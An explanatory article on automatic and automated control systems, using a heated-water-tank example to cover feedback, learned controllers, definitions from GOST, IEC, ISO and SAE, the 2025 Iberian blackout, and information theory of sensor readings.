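# Automatic and Automated Control Systems: From Data to Decision, and Where Learned Components Enter

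## The control loop and the example used throughout

Control engineering deals with making a physical system behave as someone wants, such as holding water at a temperature, an aircraft on its heading, or a refinery within its limits. Someone or something has to measure the system, work out what condition it is in, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Russian-language engineering classifies systems by which of these steps a machine can do alone. A system is "automatic" if its loop runs without a person and "automated" if people keep some of the functions. The question of what a machine can do alone has become harder since engineers began to replace steps written by hand with steps learned from data, because the arguments that justify a hand-written rule may not hold for a learned one.

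### The parts of a loop

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether or not it is a factory. In lecture slides from the University of Illinois, sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators act on the plant, and the controller processes the sensors' signals and drives the actuators according to a rule called the control law. In a house with a thermostat, the rooms are the plant and the furnace is the actuator. The temperature set on the dial is the target value, which other texts call the reference or the set point. Doors opening, the weather and the number of people in the house are disturbances, which are influences on the temperature that the controller does not determine.

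Electropedia's *control system* (2013), an entry in the standard vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also counts the element that supplies the target value as part of a closed-loop system. This matters because a loop can run for years without human involvement and still depend on a target that a person once entered. Sensors cannot always measure the controlled quantity directly. Smith (1970), describing computer control of industrial plants, noted that a controller has to infer some of the quantities it should hold steady, perhaps product quality, from measurements of other things.

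Open-loop control acts on a schedule. A heater on a timer, for example, comes on at six whether or not the room is cold. Electropedia's *closed-loop control* (2013) describes closed-loop control as a process in which a quantity is repeatedly or continuously measured, compared with its target and adjusted towards it, so that the quantity influences itself. The path that carries the result back is called feedback. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook, defines feedback more generally as two or more changing systems connected so that each influences the other.

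*Automatic control theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the standard reason for not calculating the right actions beforehand. A precomputed programme is usually unstable under even small changes, especially in where the plant starts and where it has to end up. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot crossing a grid. When wind pushes the robot off its row, a fixed list of moves carries it past the goal, but a rule that assigns a move to every square still gets it there. Such a rule is a policy, which maps what the controller knows or measures to an action.

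Gammelli and colleagues define the state of a plant as the smallest set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the plant will behave, regardless of how it reached that state. Which numbers the state includes depends on the task. A car's position, heading and speed may be enough for driving through a city, but for racing the engineer has to add tyres and suspension. A model describes how the state responds to inputs and how the measurements depend on the state.

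### A tank of water

A tank of heated water is enough to put numbers on all of this. Let x be the deviation from the target temperature in degrees, so that x = 3 means three degrees too warm. Once a minute the controller picks a heater adjustment u, and the deviation becomes

x(next) = x + u + w

Here u is the change in degrees that the heater makes, counted from the setting that just balances the tank's normal heat loss. A negative u means running the heater below that setting. The disturbance w stands for cold water coming in, a draught, a lid left off. The thermometer has errors of its own and reads

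y = x + v

Both w and v average zero and take a fresh random value every minute. The variance of a random quantity is the average of its squared distance from its mean. The variance is 1 for w and 2 for v, so a typical disturbance is about 1 degree and a typical reading error is about 1.4 degrees. The controller receives the reading y, not x itself.

What counts as good control? The tank has a cost per minute of

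x² + 2u²

Squaring makes a deviation of 4 degrees count sixteen times as much as a deviation of 1 degree, and the second term penalizes working the heater hard. The designer chose both terms; they are not properties of the water. With 20 in place of the 2, the same mathematics would produce a controller that drives the heater less hard.

The state of this plant is the single number x, and the two equations are its model. This simplified model leaves out that a real tank loses heat faster when it is hotter, that its heater has a maximum output, and that heat takes time to reach the thermometer.

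Suppose first that the water starts on target and the heater stays at its standing setting, u = 0. Nothing corrects for the disturbances, so they add up. The variance of x is 1 after one minute, 2 after two and 60 after an hour, when the water is typically almost 8 degrees off target. Changing the heater setting on a schedule fixed in advance can shift the average temperature but not the spread.

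Now close the loop in the crudest way, by cancelling whatever the thermometer shows: u = −y. Then

x(next) = x − (x + v) + w = w − v

The old deviation has dropped out, and the variance of x stays at 3 for as long as the loop runs. But the heater now responds to the thermometer's errors as strongly as it does to real changes. The readings have variance 3 + 2 = 5, so the average cost is 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 per minute. Leaving the heater alone gives a lower cost for the first twelve minutes, but a far higher one by the end of the day. A more aggressive rule does worse. With u = −3y, a deviation of 1 degree turns into −2, then 4, then −8, even with a perfect thermometer and no disturbance. FBSwiki lists both problems as drawbacks of feedback, which can carry sensor noise into the plant and can make a system unstable.

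### One minute, with and without a person

At the start of one minute, the water is 2 degrees above target. The thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, so it shows the water 4 degrees above target. Earlier readings gave good reason to expect the water to be on target. The disturbance will add half a degree during the minute.

In the oldest arrangement, a person does every step: reading the dial, judging how far to trust it, deciding what to do, and turning the knob. Someone who takes the reading at face value turns the heater down by 4 degrees, and the water ends the minute at 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5. Someone who knows this thermometer, and remembers that the water was fine a minute ago, might turn the heater down by only 1, so that the water ends at +1.5. The water is equally far from its target in both cases, but the heater effort is 32 for the large correction and 2 for the small one.

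A computer beside the dial can act as an adviser. It weighs the reading of 4 against the expected 0 according to their variances and estimates 2 degrees, which is correct in this case. It then displays a recommendation to turn the heater down by 1. The display has no effect on the water unless the operator acts on it. The operator may follow the recommendation, or ignore it because of an upcoming delivery of cold water that isn't in the computer's data. The operator may also be on the phone and make no adjustment, in which case u = 0.

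| Heater adjustment u | Cost in this minute | Deviation at the next minute | Cost of that deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody acts) | 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| −1 (the recommendation) | 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| −4 (the reading at face value) | 36 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

Doing nothing looks like the best choice over a single minute, so a controller that evaluated only the current minute would never adjust the heater. The recommended action becomes worthwhile only when the next minute is also counted.

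In the remaining arrangement, the computer does everything. It makes the same estimate and picks the same −1, but sends the number to the heater as a command that takes effect automatically. The code may be identical to the adviser's, but there is no longer a person who could stop a bad number from reaching the heater. If the thermometer sticks at 4, this controller keeps turning the heater down by more than a degree a minute, and the water gets colder. A person turning the knob would probably touch the tank to check, though an operator who had followed good advice for a year might not.

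Among these arrangements, some fully automatic systems came long before others that relied on people. Boulton and Watt fitted the centrifugal governor to steam engines at the end of the 1780s. It needed no person in its loop because, as Åström and Kumar (2014) point out in *Control*, it combined sensing, control and actuation in one device. In Paris in 1914, Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence showed an aircraft stabiliser that detected the aircraft's position against a platform of four gyroscopes and corrected pitch and roll. Yet a quarter of a century later, manual control of anti-aircraft guns could still take up to 14 operators to find an aircraft, predict its position and aim, according to Bissell in *A History of Automatic Control*. Digital computers entered industrial plants partly as advisers. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes a computer that calculates "operating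 guides" and shows them to the operator in time to use them. In March 1959 a computer went on line at Texaco's Port Arthur refinery with 103 measurements and 14 outputs. Only five of the outputs controlled valves directly, and the other nine adjusted the set points of ordinary analogue controllers, as Bennett (2002) records in *Control and the Digital Computer*. From November 1962, a computer at Imperial Chemical Industries' soda ash plant in Fleetwood ran 98 control loops directly. Monsanto had tried the same idea for three months in Texas earlier that year.

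### Learning a step from data

So far, a designer has supplied everything in the tank's controller, including the equations and the rule. Machine learning gets some of it from data. It starts with a formula that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and looks for the values that fit the data best. Suppose nobody knows how strong the heater is, so b is unknown in the model x(next) = x + b·u + w. An engineer tries two settings and measures the results with an accurate thermometer. With u = −1 the water cools by 0.8 degrees, and with u = −2 it cools by 2.4. The sum of the squared prediction errors is smallest when b = (0.8 + 4.8) / (1 + 4) = 1.12. The true value is 1. The estimate is slightly off because of the disturbances, and more minutes of data would bring it closer. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same procedure for robots, which record what they did and what happened next,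 and note that it is essentially what control engineers call system identification.

A neural network is a formula of this sort with many more parameters. It passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of what it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error. With enough units, a network can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs, which makes it attractive where nobody can write the relation down, such as detecting a pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image. This flexibility also means that a network with too many parameters for its data will fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern. An engineer can seldom learn much from the weights about why the network produced a particular output, whereas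 b = 1.12 can be checked against the heater's data sheet.

Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer. For the tank, the examples could come from a skilled operator's logbook, with thermometer readings as inputs and heater adjustments as answers. A network trained on the log becomes a policy, and copying an expert's actions in this way is called behaviour cloning. It needs no cost function or model of the tank, but it does need a good operator, because the network also learns to copy the errors in the log.

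Reinforcement learning does not need to be given the answers. The learner tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. For the tank, the natural reward is the cost with its sign reversed. The benefit of an action may arrive late, as it did in the minute described above, where turning the heater down looked worse than doing nothing until the next minute's cost came in. Over a long run of actions, it becomes hard to tell which ones produced the result. The learner also has to try actions that it has no evidence for yet, and on a real tank some of those will scald somebody. Gammelli and colleagues count this exploration, and the number of trials needed, among the main obstacles to using the method on robots. Trials in a simulator are easy to run and harm nobody, but the policy then learns to control the simulator,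 which may behave differently from the real tank.

That last problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. If the operator in the logbook never let the water stray more than 3 degrees from the target, the log holds almost no information about what to do at 10 degrees, and the network's output there is whatever its weights happen to produce. The crude rule u = −y may perform poorly, but anyone can work out beforehand what it does at 10 degrees. A feedback loop makes the problem worse because the controller's actions affect its next readings. In behaviour cloning, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, small errors accumulate until the learner reaches states that the expert seldom or never visited. A network that sets the heater slightly too high each minute can warm the water beyond the range the operator logged,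 where there is no reason to expect its errors to stay small.

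## Manual, automated, automatic and autonomous: how to tell them apart

A network that slowly overheats a tank does less damage if someone is assigned to watch the tank. Engineers have names for the ways a person and a machine can divide the work, but their meanings vary between countries and standards committees. Most of the confusion comes from two Russian terms, *avtomaticheskaya* (no person in the loop) and *avtomatizirovannaya* (people keep some functions). They are usually translated as "automatic" and "automated", which some English-language standards use interchangeably.

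### The Russian definitions

GOST 34.003-90, *Automated Systems. Terms and Definitions* (1990), is the Soviet state standard for this vocabulary. It defines an automated system as one that consists of personnel and a set of means for automating their work, and that carries out an information technology for performing established functions. "Information technology" here covers any method of using computers to collect, store, process, transmit and use data. The set of means includes every component except the people, and is not an automated system on its own.

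According to an appendix to the standard, a person and means of automation carry out an automated process together, while an automatic process runs without a person taking part. The main text also uses the term "non-automated mode" for when a person alone performs a function of the system. The labels therefore apply to single functions as well as to whole systems. An automated system may run some of its functions automatically and leave others entirely to an operator.

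The distinction mattered in practice because of the computers that Soviet factories and ministries began to install in the 1960s for planning, accounting and supply. Such an installation was called an ASU, short for *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*. *Upravleniya* means both "control" and "management", so the abbreviation covered both a refinery's control room and a factory's planning office. Control engineers already had a well-developed theory of automatic systems, but they could not simply apply it to a factory. One reason, according to Chertovskoy's *Control Theory* (2023), is that planning in such a system becomes a process of its own and keeps changing while the factory runs. Another is that a production plan has no effect until somebody with authority issues it and other people act on it.

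For the same reason, the components of an automated system in GOST include paperwork. "Organisational support" means the documents that set out the rights and duties of users and operating staff, and "legal support" means the rules on the legal status of whatever the system produces. A thermostat needs no such documents. The standard came into force on 1 January 1992, a few days after the Soviet Union dissolved, but the vocabulary survived. *Theory of Control* (Agaev, Aleskerov and colleagues, 2024), a glossary of more than 1,000 terms from the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, now includes ERP systems, the software companies use to plan their resources, in the enterprise ASU.

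The glossary defines automated control as control with a person in the loop and, unlike the standard, specifies which functions that person keeps. These are either the most general functions, such as setting goals or supervising, or functions that do not lend themselves to automation. Better technology can remove the second reason for keeping a person. For example, nobody could automate judging from a camera picture whether a weld is sound in 1990, but this may be routine for a neural network today. The first reason can remain however good the machine is, because people may still want to choose the goals.

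The same glossary defines automatic control as control in which both the controlling and the controlled system are technical or cybernetic objects, so the loop contains no person. Read strictly, this definition excludes systems that control people. A computer that set every worker's tasks without consulting a manager would not be an automatic control system, because the system it controlled would consist partly of people.

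### Where Chertovskoy's classes overlap

Chertovskoy tries to sharpen the distinction by looking at who or what carries out each stage of the control cycle. The cycle starts from a goal and a plan. Measurement establishes the current state, a check finds deviations from the plan, and an analysis looks for their causes. The remaining stages are drawing up possible decisions, comparing them by a criterion and picking one. If people work at every stage, control is manual and is usually called management. If only computers work at every stage, control is automatic. If computers work at one or more stages, the system is automated.

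He then divides automated systems into three classes. In a retrieval system, the computer handles planning, measurement and checking, and a person does the rest. In an advisory system, the computer works at all stages and offers its decisions as advice to a manager, who makes the final choice. In a controlling system, the computer also works at all stages, but he does not mention a manager making the final choice.

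The controlling class is hard to tell from an automatic system. It has computers at every stage, which is nearly his definition of automatic control, and he adds that some people also call automatic systems "information-controlling". The two might differ in that automatic control has only computers at every stage, whereas a controlling system might have people working alongside them. The one he goes on to describe does have a manager, a dispatcher and workshops on three levels. But in that case, the list of stages at which a computer works can't distinguish the controlling class from the advisory class, which also has a computer at every stage.

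The heated tank presents the same difficulty. The adviser beside the dial recommends −1 and the fully automatic controller commands it, but the computer works at the same stages in both. A usable test must therefore check at each stage whether the process can continue if no person does anything. GOST comes close to this when it separates two functions of an industrial ASU. A "control function" runs from obtaining information about the plant to carrying out the chosen action. An "information function" ends when the staff, or somebody outside the system, receive the information.

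### The international vocabularies

The International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia defines two extremes. In *manual operation* (2013), a human operator performs all functions of the control equipment. In *automatic operation* (2013), the equipment performs all of them without any action by an operator. Everything in between needs another name, and Electropedia's terms are not quite consistent here. Its entry for the adjective *manual* (2013) covers any process or equipment that requires human intervention under specified conditions. A controller that a person must reset every Monday is manual by that definition, but it is far from meeting the definition of manual operation.

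The phrase about specified conditions recurs across these standards and is their most useful part. Electropedia's definition of *automatic control* (1984) already tied control without human intervention to "predetermined conditions". Every system is automatic only under certain conditions. The tank's controller might be automatic while the thermometer works and the inflow stays below some figure, but outside those conditions it may need a person or fail.

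ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines "automatic", "automation" and "automated" in a single entry, without the Russian distinction between automatic and automated. All three describe a process or system that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention". The committee took an older definition of "automatic" and added the other two words as terms of equal standing. GOST, however, gives "automated system" as the official English equivalent for a system that includes personnel. If a contract translated from Russian specifies an automated system for a chemical plant, a reader who follows the Russian standard will expect operators, while one who follows the international standard may expect none.

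"Autonomous", by contrast, has a very demanding definition in ISO/IEC, which requires a system to be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A tank controller that retrains itself every night on the day's data would not qualify, because it would still be minimising the objective function its designer wrote. To qualify, it would have to set itself a higher target temperature than anyone had specified, or extend its control to the building next door. Systems that operate under external intervention, control or oversight are "heteronomous" in the same standard. A driverless taxi is heteronomous as long as a company supervises it and determines where it may run.

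The requirements for autonomy are different and less demanding on ships. ISO's *Vocabulary related to autonomous ship systems* (2022) applies "autonomy" to processes or equipment that are, under certain conditions, "designed and verified to be controlled by automation, without human assistance". The design must be verified, but the system doesn't have to be able to change its own goals. The document also advises writers to specify the processes, period or conditions rather than use the word alone. For example, "collision avoidance is autonomous in open water for up to eight hours" would follow this advice, but "the ship is autonomous" would not. For "automatic", the committee changed the IEC's wording from "functions" without human control to "can function" without it, so a loop is still automatic when an officer is standing beside it. "Automated" has no entry of its own.

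SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) avoids the term "autonomous". Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but casual usage later made it a synonym for "automated". This wider usage hides whether a vehicle depends on outside communication, and "cooperative" would be a more accurate term for one that does. In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, because they follow algorithms and users' commands.

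SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for hardware and software that can perform the whole moment-to-moment task of driving on a sustained basis. At one of SAE's levels of automation, a person must still be ready to take over on request. "Automated" in SAE's usage therefore covers both systems that need a person and systems that don't.

| Source | Does "automated" mean "automatic"? | What does "autonomous" mean? |
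|---|---|---|
| GOST | No. People take part in an automated process and not in an automatic one | No entry, though local devices can perform a function "autonomously", by themselves |
| Agaev and colleagues | No | Able to perform tasks or make decisions without human intervention |
| ISO/IEC | Yes, in a single entry | Able to change its own goal or domain of use |
| ISO (ships) | No entry for "automated" | Designed and verified to run without human assistance, under certain conditions |
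| SAE International | Not always. The design may count on a person to take over | A word to avoid |

Definitions of "autonomous" differ so much that the word is uninformative unless the writer says which one applies. A thermostat is autonomous under the Moscow glossary's definition, while ISO/IEC's excludes a fleet of driverless taxis. The Russian distinction between "automatic" and "automated" is worth keeping in English because English has no other short way to say whether a system includes people by design.

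### How automatic is the tank?

The IEC's Electropedia also defines a *degree of automation* (2013), the "proportion of automatic functions to the entire set of functions" of a system or plant. According to a note in the entry, this figure makes sense only if the system's limits are stated and each function has a weight.

Control of the tank can be divided into five functions: setting the target, measuring the temperature, estimating the true deviation, choosing the heater adjustment and carrying it out. Suppose a person sets the target and the computer does everything else. With equal weights, the degree of automation is 4/5, or 80%. An engineer who thinks setting the target matters as much as the other four functions together would give it a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. The degree of automation for the same tank is then 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, or 50%.

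Other weightings are just as easy to defend. If the person sets the target once a year and the computer performs its four functions every minute, we can count individual operations instead. The computer then performs about 2.1 million a year and the person one, so the degree of automation is above 99.9999%. The result also depends on how the functions are listed. Splitting "carrying it out" into sending a signal and switching the heater gives six functions and a degree of automation of 83%. If the engineer defines the system so that the target comes from outside it, the figure is 100%.

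A worse problem is that the score doesn't show which function the person performs. Consider a second tank, where a timetable sets the target and the computer measures, estimates and chooses, but a person has to turn the knob. With equal weights, it also scores 80%. If the thermometer sticks at a reading 4 degrees too warm, the person at the second tank has a chance every minute to notice that something is wrong and leave the knob alone, while the person who set the first tank's target last March has no such chance. The two tanks are therefore very different when deciding whether the computer may run by itself, even though their scores are the same.

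The measure can still be useful for tracking one plant over the years if the engineers fix the list and the weights once and publish them with the result. The SAE classification does not allow this kind of calculation. SAE International calls it incorrect to describe a driving feature as level 2.5 or 4.7, because a fraction would blur the division of roles that each level defines.

### Hard cases

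A household thermostat is the standard classroom example of automatic control. The IEC's Electropedia likewise uses a temperature controller with a set reference value as an example of a self-acting system in its entry for *automaton* (2013). The thermostat is harder to classify using the Russian texts, because someone in the house chose 20 degrees. According to Agaev and colleagues, goal-setting is the function that people keep in automated control. Chertovskoy includes the goal and the plan in the control cycle, so a person who supplies them carries out a stage of it.

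Both answers are right, but they describe different loops. The loop that compares the room temperature with 20 degrees and switches the furnace runs for weeks without a person, so it is automatic. The slower loop around it depends on a person, who feels cold, remembers the last gas bill and turns the dial. Calling the thermostat automatic is harmless as long as everyone knows that this refers to the fast loop.

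According to the note to Electropedia's entry on the degree of automation, operation is fully automatic if every function except switching on and off is automated. (The IEC, too, uses "automated" here to mean "automatic".) The exemption for switching on seems right, because otherwise even a washing machine would not count as automatic. The exemption for switching off is harmless if an operator stops the machine at the end of a shift. But if the safety of people nearby depends on an operator pressing a stop button in time, stopping the machine is a control function with a deadline, yet the machine can still count as fully automatic when a person has to do it.

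The definitions disagree most about a supervisor who never intervenes. Suppose someone watches the tank's display for a year and never touches anything. Under the IEC's definition, the tank is in automatic operation because no operator acts. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, it is both automatic and heteronomous because it functions without intervention but under oversight. Under the Moscow glossary, it is automated because supervision is one of the functions that people keep. ISO's ship vocabulary lists monitoring as one of four modes in which an operator can exercise control, even though a monitoring operator takes no action to influence the processes that the ship needs.

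SAE's document has the best answer to this case, which is to classify a feature by its design and ignore how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a car that may prompt them to take over is still responsible for responding. Likewise, a feature designed to need no supervision does not start to need it because the maker puts a test driver in the seat. For the tank, this makes the year of inactivity irrelevant, and the classification depends on what the designer assumed. If the designer relies on the supervisor to notice a stuck thermometer, the supervisor is part of the system and the system is automated. If the controller detects the fault and shuts off the heater by itself, the system does not depend on the supervisor.

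A weakness of a rule based on design is that a system counts as properly supervised even when its designer has given a person a duty that no one could perform. With the thermometer stuck, the water cools by more than a degree a minute, so a supervisor who checks once an hour will find it some 60 degrees too cold or, more likely, frozen. The classification does not cover whether a person could actually do the assigned job in the time available.

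Large plants combine all of these cases. A refinery has hundreds of loops that hold a flow or a pressure without human help, but it also has a control room staffed by people. GOST calls the small loops "systems of local automatics", meaning sets of devices that perform a control or monitoring function of the larger ASU by themselves. Automatic systems are therefore parts of automated ones, and a plant can gain automatic loops for decades and still be automated rather than automatic. At Port Arthur in 1959, the computer that adjusted the set points of other controllers added another automatic layer between the valves and the staff.

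### The grid, and what operators could not do in time

The electricity grid is layered in this way. In Europe its alternating current cycles 50 times a second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators have to supply more power than their turbines deliver, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Governors, the descendants of Boulton and Watt's device, open valves within seconds, without waiting for anyone's approval. Over the following minutes, people in control rooms change the output of power stations, switch lines and telephone neighbouring operators. This division of labour works because the automatic loops handle the fast part of the problem and leave the operators a slower one.

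Voltage also has to stay within limits, and in Spain the division was different. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage, as do long lines that carry little current. A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, so connecting one lowers the voltage.

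On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. In the half hour before, there were two episodes of power swinging back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by following an agreed protocol, which included reducing exports and reconnecting internal lines (Power Magazine, *Anatomy of a Blackout*). These measures also raised the voltage in Spain. Because the voltage had at times been low during the swings, operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors that they would soon have needed to bring it down.

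From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected itself because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more within the next two seconds. The generators that dropped out had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer tripped, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. According to the section of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. European rules for classifying incidents count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

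Connecting shunt reactors or disconnecting capacitors could have held the voltage down, but ENTSO-E reports that operators in Spain switched both by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use. Operators could not connect the remaining 42% in time because somebody had to see the problem, decide which reactor to use and give the order. The American research institute EPRI also found that automatic switching of such devices was not widespread in Spain and that this limited the system's ability to respond quickly.

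The panel found no single root cause of the blackout, so it can't be blamed simply on slow people. The reactors were one of several contributing factors, and several of the others were automatic. Spanish wind and solar plants ran with a fixed ratio of reactive to real power. At a fixed ratio, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 of real power absorbs only 10 when its output halves, whatever the voltage. This control is fully automatic, but it is open-loop with respect to voltage because it uses no voltage feedback. Some conventional power stations delivered less voltage support than the rules required. Protective devices at many plants had settings that departed from the requirements, and according to Power Magazine, some disconnected their plants without any delay at voltages below the level at which the rules allowed it.

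The last-resort protection was also automatic. When the frequency fell, schemes in both countries disconnected pumps and customers to bring demand back in line with supply. The panel found that the schemes activated as designed, but they did not stop the collapse. They were designed mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers probably did not help with the overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

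The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Even much more inertia in the system would not have avoided the loss of synchronism, according to the report as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. The idle 42% therefore looks important, and the panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors. Automatic reactors alone might not have been enough to save the grid, since much would have depended on their settings. An automatic device with a one-minute delay would have been no better than an operator. Transformers that adjust voltage automatically have dead zones and built-in delays to avoid needless operation, according to slides from EPRG (2026), an energy policy group at Cambridge.

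The Moscow glossary's account of why people stay in a loop does not explain why people switched the reactors by hand. Switching a coil when the voltage crosses a limit is not goal-setting or supervision, and it can be automated. ENTSO-E (2026) describes the panel's solutions as already technologically deployable. People did the job because they always had, and for most of the grid's history they were quick enough. An inventory of any real system will probably include functions that a person still performs only because nobody has reviewed the arrangement.

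Even if the reactors were automated, someone would still have to choose the voltage they should hold. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts in transient conditions, while the harmonised European range ends at 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. The permitted range therefore ended at or just below the voltage at which generators could start to disconnect. Regulators had set those limits long before 28 April, outside every control loop on the grid. The panel recommends that Spain apply the European range strictly.

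## Data, information and knowledge in a control system

An operator who sees a reading of 430 kilovolts on the Spanish grid cannot tell from the number alone whether to act. The operator also needs to know the permitted range, the meter's accuracy and the effect of connecting a reactor. Management writers and control engineers both sort all of this into data, information and knowledge, but they use the words differently and disagree about whether a computer can create information by processing data.

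### The management pyramid

The management version is usually traced to a 1989 article by the systems theorist Russell Ackoff. *The Knowledge Pyramid* (Frické, 2019) quotes and examines his definitions. Data are symbols that represent properties of objects and events, like the daily temperatures that an unmanned weather station records. Information is data selected or processed to answer a question beginning with a word such as "who", "when" or "how many". For example, a computer can calculate the average temperature in July from the daily readings, though the station may not have stored that average. Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions and "makes control of a system possible". Wisdom is judgement about what is worth pursuing, and Ackoff thought people would never be able to assign it to machines.

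Ackoff also placed a level called understanding between knowledge and wisdom, which most later writers leave out. He estimated that the average human mind consists of 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and virtually no wisdom. As Frické remarks, Ackoff seems to have made these numbers up. Other authors drew the hierarchy as a pyramid, and it became known as DIKW, for data, information, knowledge and wisdom.

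*The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) reviews how widely read textbooks present the hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom. The textbooks typically define each level in terms of the one below it, but Rowley found less agreement on the processes that turn one level into the next. This is the gap that matters most to engineers, because they have to build those processes. The definitions are not settled either. Frické mentions a survey in which 45 leading researchers produced 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge.

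### The same words in control theory

The glossary by Agaev and colleagues defines a sensor but has no entry for data. In a controller the word simply means the readings. For *informatsiya*, information, the glossary gives four senses:

- a message, or particulars about some state of affairs
- uncertainty that receiving messages reduces or removes
- signals considered together with their syntax, meaning and use
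- the transmission or reflection of variety in any objects and processes, living or not

A shift report that repeats yesterday's figures is information in the everyday sense of a message, but it removes no uncertainty for someone who read yesterday's report. Control engineers mostly need to define information as the removal of uncertainty, because they can calculate how much uncertainty a message removes.

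The glossary defines *znanie* (knowledge) as either the reflection of reality in consciousness or a body of particulars in some field. Only the second sense applies to devices such as thermostats, which are not conscious. It covers the contents of a heater's data sheet or a controller's memory. The glossary's entry on knowledge extraction fits this sense, since it describes getting knowledge from documents and conversations with experts into a format that a computer can accept. In this sense, a controller's knowledge is its model of the plant, the limits it must stay within and the criterion by which it compares actions.

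| Term | Ackoff's hierarchy | A controller | The tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Symbols that represent properties | Readings | +4 on the thermometer |
| Information | Data processed to answer a question | Reduction in uncertainty about the state | The variance falls from 2 to 1 |
| Knowledge | Know-how that turns information into instructions | Model, limits and criterion | x(next) = x + u + w, a noise variance of 2, a cost of x² + 2u² |
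| Wisdom | Judgement about ends | No usual counterpart | Someone's choice of target and of the 2 in the cost |

The criterion is hard to classify as knowledge about the tank because it only records what the designer wanted. It can't be wrong about the water, as the equation for x(next) can. Ackoff would count choosing the criterion as wisdom. Once chosen, it is stored as a number next to the noise variance, and an automatic controller can apply the designer's value judgement every minute without making one of its own.

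### What one reading is worth

At the start of the minute described earlier, the controller predicted that the water would be on target, at 0, with a variance of 2. Its estimate from the minute before had a variance of 1, and the disturbance added another 1. The thermometer now reads +4, and its noise also has a variance of 2.

To combine the two numbers, the controller weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Both precisions are ½, so

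estimate = (½ × 0 + ½ × 4) / (½ + ½) = +2

If the errors are independent, the precisions add up, so the estimate has a precision of 1 and a variance of 1. It is typically off by about 1 degree, compared with 1.4 degrees for the prediction or the reading alone. Engineers call this repeated cycle of predicting and correcting a Kalman filter.

Claude Shannon's information theory puts a number on the improvement. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the tank's errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a variance of σ² corresponds to an entropy of ½·log2(2πeσ²). Subtracting the entropy after the reading from the entropy before it cancels everything except the variances:

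information = ½·log2(2/1) = 0.5 bit

A full bit would halve the typical error. This takes three readings in the same minute, because a second lowers the variance only to 2/3 and a third lowers it to 1/2. Three are enough only if their errors are independent, and a thermometer mounted too close to the heater will be wrong in the same direction each time. The next disturbance also brings the variance back to 2, so the controller needs another half bit every minute to maintain the same accuracy.

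How much information a reading supplies also depends on the information the controller already had. If the controller has just been switched on and its prediction has a variance of 200, the same +4 reading from the same thermometer lowers the variance to about 2 and supplies 3.3 bits.

All of these figures assume that the noise variance is correct. Suppose the thermometer has just worn out and its noise variance is really 8, but the controller still uses 2. It gives the reading a weight of one half, as before, and the true variance of the estimate is

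¼ × 2 + ¼ × 8 = 2.5

That is worse than the variance of 2 the controller had without any reading, yet it still calculates a variance of 1 and a gain of half a bit. With the correct noise figure, it would have given the reading a weight of one fifth and reached a variance of 1.6. The worn thermometer still supplied about 0.16 bit of information, but because the controller's knowledge included the wrong noise figure, using the reading made its estimate worse.

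### Why later steps cannot add to a reading

It is tempting to think that better software could get more than half a bit out of the thermometer. A theorem called the data processing inequality rules this out. Let X be the true state, Y the reading and Z anything calculated from the reading without other access to X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. In words, nothing calculated from a reading can contain more information about the state than the reading does.

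The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together provide about X is the same whichever of them comes first:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Someone who already has the reading learns nothing more about the water from a number calculated from that reading, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. I(X; Y | Z) is never negative. Therefore, I(X; Z) cannot be larger than I(X; Y).

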